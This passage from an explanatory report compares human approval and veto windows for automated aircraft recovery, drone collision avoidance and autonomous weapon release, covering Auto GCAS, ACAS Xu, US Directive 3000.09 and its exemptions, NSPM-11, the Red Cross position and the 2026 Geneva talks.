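Waiting that long also makes a pilot's inaction much stronger evidence that the pilot needs help. Suppose a pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one steep dive out of 1,000. If the system acted when half of the alert pilots had yet to pull up, it would interrupt about 500 alert pilots for each incapacitated pilot it saved. If it waited until only one alert pilot in 1,000 had yet to pull up, it would interrupt about one for each pilot saved. Delay is usually a drawback of a veto window, but here it prevents most of the unnecessary interruptions.

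The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, reports that the system saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction on F-16s in 2014 and July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student had passed out and was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft recovered. The counts come from organisations with an interest in the system, but a pilot regaining consciousness in a climbing aircraft is hard to explain without it. The counts do not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force designed it to prevent up to 98% of the types of accident it had seen.

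The complaints are harder to count. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots but gives no number for unwanted recoveries. In the first year, trust was moderate at best, early errors had caused uncertainty, and some units flew with the system switched off. In the second, trust had grown, but pilots were increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance. By the third, trust was very high and engineers were preparing a fix. Stories and a video of the student's rescue helped to raise trust, so the surveys are weak evidence of how often the system went wrong. Survey responses also fell from 142 to 77.

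The US Navy is now adopting the system too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Drones can copy only part of this design. A fighter can wait until the last few seconds because it can pull up hard. In the example above, a drone turning at 3 degrees per second has to start about nine seconds before the aircraft would meet to avoid a near mid-air collision, and much earlier to leave a margin for error. ACAS Xu therefore issues its advisory while many alert pilots could still act, so an automatic response will pre-empt some of them.

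Other aircraft are also harder to avoid than the ground because they can turn, while the ground is fixed and mapped. In 2017, the Air Force flight-tested a version of the ground-avoidance system for fighters that also avoids other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory later said that this version was ready except for a suitable data link, which the aircraft need to share their positions.

### Why the pilot still makes the early manoeuvres

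According to Smith and colleagues, the detect-and-avoid standard always assumes that pilots respond to cautions by hand, and makes automation optional for resolution advisories. One reason is that pilots have time to respond to a caution. They have about a minute between a caution at 90 seconds and an advisory at 30, and the pilots with several drones needed about 20 seconds.

Thinking may take up less than half of those 20 seconds. The helicopter pilots, who used a stick and didn't have to consult air traffic control, responded to cautions in 3.9 seconds. In the ACAS Xu simulation, drone pilots who used a mouse and keyboard and had to speak to air traffic control took about 17 seconds. Speaking to the controller is worthwhile because the controller may already have told the other aircraft to turn. The guidance in the multi-drone study projected both aircraft along their current paths and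 ignored where either intended to go.

Automating the early guidance is also risky because ACAS Xu does not coordinate it between aircraft. When two aircraft both receive resolution advisories, the system makes sure that they turn or climb in compatible directions, but the earlier guidance has no such check. Stroeve and colleagues simulated two drones whose modelled pilots followed that guidance exactly. With a 4.5-second delay, the drones kept swerving towards and away from each other until the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed. With ten more seconds for a call to the controller, they got past each other. Adding realistic sensor errors broke the deadlock in seven runs out of ten. Stroeve and colleagues think human pilots would be unlikely to keep swerving for so long, but an autopilot programmed to follow the guidance might.

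The slower response was worse overall, however. Across 72 kinds of encounter with sensor errors, and with the pilots also obeying resolution advisories, the drones lost well clear in 0.8% of runs without the call to the controller and 3.9% with it. The standard deals with this by letting the pilot act without the controller's consent if the conflict is too urgent for a request or the controller takes too long to reply.

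Most of these requirements come from two documents, DO-365 for detect-and-avoid systems in general and DO-386 for ACAS Xu. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021) reports that RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published DO-386 in December 2020. The European version is ED-275. According to an RTCA committee record (2021), DO-386 has no operational description of its own and relies on the one written for detect-and-avoid systems, so designers need to read the two together. International rules covered crewed aircraft first, when ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced the ACAS X versions for them. Standards bodies revise these documents, so anyone designing a drone in 2026 should check for later editions before relying on the 5-second figure or on permission to automate the response.

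## Weapon release

A drone can usually reverse a wrong turn but cannot recall a bomb, so the case for management by consent is stronger for weapon release than for rerouting or avoiding traffic. However, some weapons are designed to stop missiles that arrive within a minute, and a crew that approves a launch too late may die.

### How much time a defence has

Suppose a radar first detects missiles 20 kilometres from a base, and the defenders must launch an interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact. One operator needs six seconds to check each missile.

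| Missile speed | Time from detection to impact | Time left to decide | Missiles she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 80 s | 60 s | 10 |
| 500 m/s | 40 s | 20 s | 3 |
| 900 m/s | 22 s | 2 s | 0 |

If ten missiles arrive together at 500 metres per second and the operator has time to check only three, the base fires at only those three under management by consent. Under management by exception it fires at all ten, and she can still veto a launch against any of the three she has checked. The argument for management by exception here is that failing to fire at a missile could do great damage to the base. The risk of a wrong launch outweighs this only if a wrong launch is both likely and very harmful.

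At 900 metres per second, a veto window is no more useful than a request for approval, so the crew's only real decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode before the attack.

The share of the automatic mode's launches that are mistaken depends heavily on when the crew switches it on. Suppose the software recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes 0.1% of friendly aircraft for missiles. During an attack by 40 missiles, with ten friendly aircraft nearby, almost all its launches would be at missiles. Over a quiet week with 1,000 friendly flights and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single missile, about 99% of its launches would be at friendly aircraft. The case for management by exception is therefore strong during an attack but disappears if the crew leaves the automatic mode on afterwards, as Patriot crews reportedly often did.

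### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In January 2023, the US Department of Defense replaced its first policy on autonomous weapons, from 2012, with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Its glossary does not define "appropriate".

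The directive's categories depend on who selects the target:

| Category | What the operator does | Closest rule | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | Consent | Software may choose when to fire |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an engagement | Exception | The weapon need not announce its action or wait |
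| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Neither | Nobody reviews the particular target |

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank them, time the shot and guide the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A drone that proposes a target and waits for approval therefore fits this category.

Some drones that follow management by exception would probably also count as semi-autonomous under the directive. In the MIT simulation, drones fired at targets on an existing list unless the participant vetoed the shot within 30 seconds. People had chosen the targets, and the software controlled only the timing. But a target can become invalid after someone has chosen it, as the called-off targets in that simulation did.

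An operator can also select many targets at once. She may choose "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but choosing a model of tank is too general. If she approves a formation of ten tanks, the weapon can then attack a tank she has never looked at individually.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon is looser than management by exception with a veto window, because it requires only that the operator be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A gun that fires immediately at approaching drones while its crew watches, ready to switch it off, could meet that definition even if nobody had time to stop the first shot. On the ten-step scale, such a gun is closer to level 7 (acts, then informs) than to level 6 (allows time for a veto).

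The directive requires the display to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, which should help prevent the mode errors discussed earlier. It also requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask the operator for further input before it continues, so the default outside those limits is to hold fire.

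The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous armed drones from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost their radio link. The 2023 text omits this rule. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a drone should do when it loses its link.

### The exemptions for defence

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its crews intend to approve every shot.

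Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review. One exemption covers local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave very little time to respond or involve more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one. The weapon must protect an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it, and it may select only military equipment ("materiel") as targets.

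This exemption fits the argument for veto-based defence because it applies when time is short and lives depend on a launch. But restricting it to equipment does not keep people out of danger, because an aircraft is equipment even when it has a crew, and the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 had people on board.

Another exemption, added in the 2023 revision, allows operator-supervised weapons to defend drones and uncrewed vessels against equipment. Its wording does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. The case for management by exception is weaker here, because the defenders lose a machine if the weapon fails to fire, while a mistaken shot may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The drone specialist Zak Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, though to qualify, the robot would have to defend itself against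 equipment, not people.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgement. In its definition of failure, the department aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean minimising risk by never attacking. It is weighing missed actions against wrong ones, as in the earlier formula, but without numbers for either.

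The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Four senior officials, including those who conduct the reviews, may request the waiver.

### Whether the department has revised it

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a White House policy on artificial intelligence in national security, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which puts the deadline at 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported that the update was due in early September.

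The department does not appear to have announced a new version by late November 2026, but it could have approved one without publishing it, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. The White House wants AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet this definition without anyone approving its attacks, because an operator with a veto can monitor and correct it. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI. Neither point requires the department to keep or drop human selection of targets.

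### Attacks on people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The first ban would require a person to select each human target, which amounts to management by consent for attacks on people. The committee also recommends limiting what other autonomous weapons can target and where, for how long, and in what situations forces can use them. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and step in.

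This position partly overlaps with the directive, since the Red Cross's limits leave room for supervised defence against missiles, which the US department exempts from senior review. The main disagreement is over autonomous weapons that attack people. The directive does not ban them, but requires proposals for them to go to the senior officials.

One argument for human approval when the target is a person rather than a missile is that a person's status can be hard to judge and can change quickly. A soldier may surrender or be wounded, and someone who looks like a soldier may be a farmer. The laws of war protect all three, and an attacker must also consider how many civilians an attack might harm.

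Part of this argument follows from the break-even ratio in the earlier sections. If software identifies enemy fighters correctly 90% of the time, a proposed attack that gets no reply should lapse whenever wrongly killing a civilian is more than nine times as bad as missing a fighter. Most attacks on people are also less urgent than missile defence, since a fighter who escapes today may be found tomorrow. The exception is an attack to protect a soldier under fire, who needs help at once.

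Better software would weaken this argument, since at 99.9% accuracy the ratio rises to 999. It would not affect the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however rarely it is wrong, or settle who answers for the mistakes that remain. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, expresses that last concern. Good enough test results might change the mind of someone who accepts only the first argument, but not of someone who accepts either of the others.

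### Whether a few seconds of approval is worth anything

Critics of management by consent argue that a person who approves an attack in a few seconds adds little except someone to blame. Evidence on automation bias partly supports this view. A large number of proposals can leave operators as little time for each decision as a short deadline would, even when each attack could wait for hours.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, and 100 of them are wrong. If she reviews them all, she has about 29 seconds for each. Suppose she catches one wrong target in five at that speed, but four in five if she spends five minutes on each. At five minutes each, she can review only 96 proposals and lets the rest lapse.

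| How she reviews | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, at 29 seconds each | 900 | 80 | 8% |
| 96, at five minutes each | 86 | 2 | 2% |

A commander could accurately say that a human approves every attack under either arrangement. The quick reviews let through 40 times as many wrong attacks, but also about ten times as many right ones.

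This shows that requiring approval is not enough on its own, but it does not favour a veto, under which the attacks she never reached would also go ahead. Supporters of consent can ask for a minimum review time, a limit on the number of proposals per person and a source of evidence separate from the software. These requirements would reduce the number of attacks, which some supporters would welcome but many commanders would not.

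The directive has no such limits. It requires the department to train operators, test weapons realistically and give people displays they can understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. The categories also give little guidance on software that only recommends targets. The CSIS paper argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a drone that attacks a target chosen by software and approved in two seconds can fall into the same category as one whose operator studied the target for an hour.

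### What the Geneva talks produced

Governments have debated these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations on an autonomous weapons agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations at a conference in Geneva that November on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

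When the conference ended on 21 November, the countries had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed themselves to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, and activists also accused the United States of blocking stronger language.

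Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that more than 100 states had pushed for a new law and that the accord may carry no legal obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

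The conference's outcome does not yet affect a designer's choice between management by consent and management by exception. The laws of war still apply to every attack, but the conference adopted no rule requiring a person to approve attacks on people, and it set no minimum time for a person to veto defensive fire. An accord in 2028 could include either requirement, though the same consensus procedure would give Russia and the United States a chance to remove it.

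### The rules that armed drones are said to follow

The crew of a conventional armed drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, flies it from the ground, chooses the target and fires the weapon. The drone does not propose attacks, so this is closer to manual control than to management by consent.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries the Bloomberg report, which covers a revision of the manual for choosing targets. The military approved the revision in April without announcing it.

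In the manual, military planners write that a human initiates actions in current systems. They expect future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a move towards management by exception. They also write that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Because of the moral and legal problems, they call for clear ethical guidelines, but the manual does not provide them.

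The official's assurance does not contradict the planners' forecast, since the assurance is about today's weapons and the forecast is about future ones. The assurance is still hard to interpret because nobody quoted in the report explains which decisions are "critical", and "AI technologies" may not include older automatic defences such as Patriot.

Less is public about combat drone wingmen, the uncrewed aircraft that several air forces are developing to accompany crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its versions Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Frank Kendall, then its secretary, told the Associated Press in 2024, after a flight in an AI-controlled F-16, that humans would always oversee such systems' use of weapons. Oversight could mean that the fighter pilot approves each shot, or that the pilot can stop a shot the drone has announced. The difference matters because the pilot is also flying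 a fighter and may have several drones to watch.

A designer could split the decision, as with the flotation device. The drone would fly into position and track an aircraft unless the pilot objected, but fire only after approval. This would not help if an enemy missile was already on its way.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because the damage from a strike looks the same whether someone approved it, ignored a countdown or never received a message. A change of software or settings could turn a consent request into a veto window without any visible change to the drone. According to the ABC News report, activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used on a limited scale in conflict zones, but that nobody has deployed them widely.

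Official documents provide only some of the missing information. Bloomberg's reporters read the new targeting manual, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard Law School clinic have urged the department to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and limit its use of waivers. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legal provision in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, sets notification requirements for those waivers. Legislators could learn from such notices which weapons skipped the senior review, but not how crews use the weapons in combat.

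The most useful evidence would be logs of operators' decisions. For each type of weapon, a military could report how many proposed attacks its operators approved, rejected or left unanswered, and how long they took to respond, without identifying any target. If operators almost never rejected a proposal, inspectors could include faulty proposals in exercises to test whether operators were approving out of habit.
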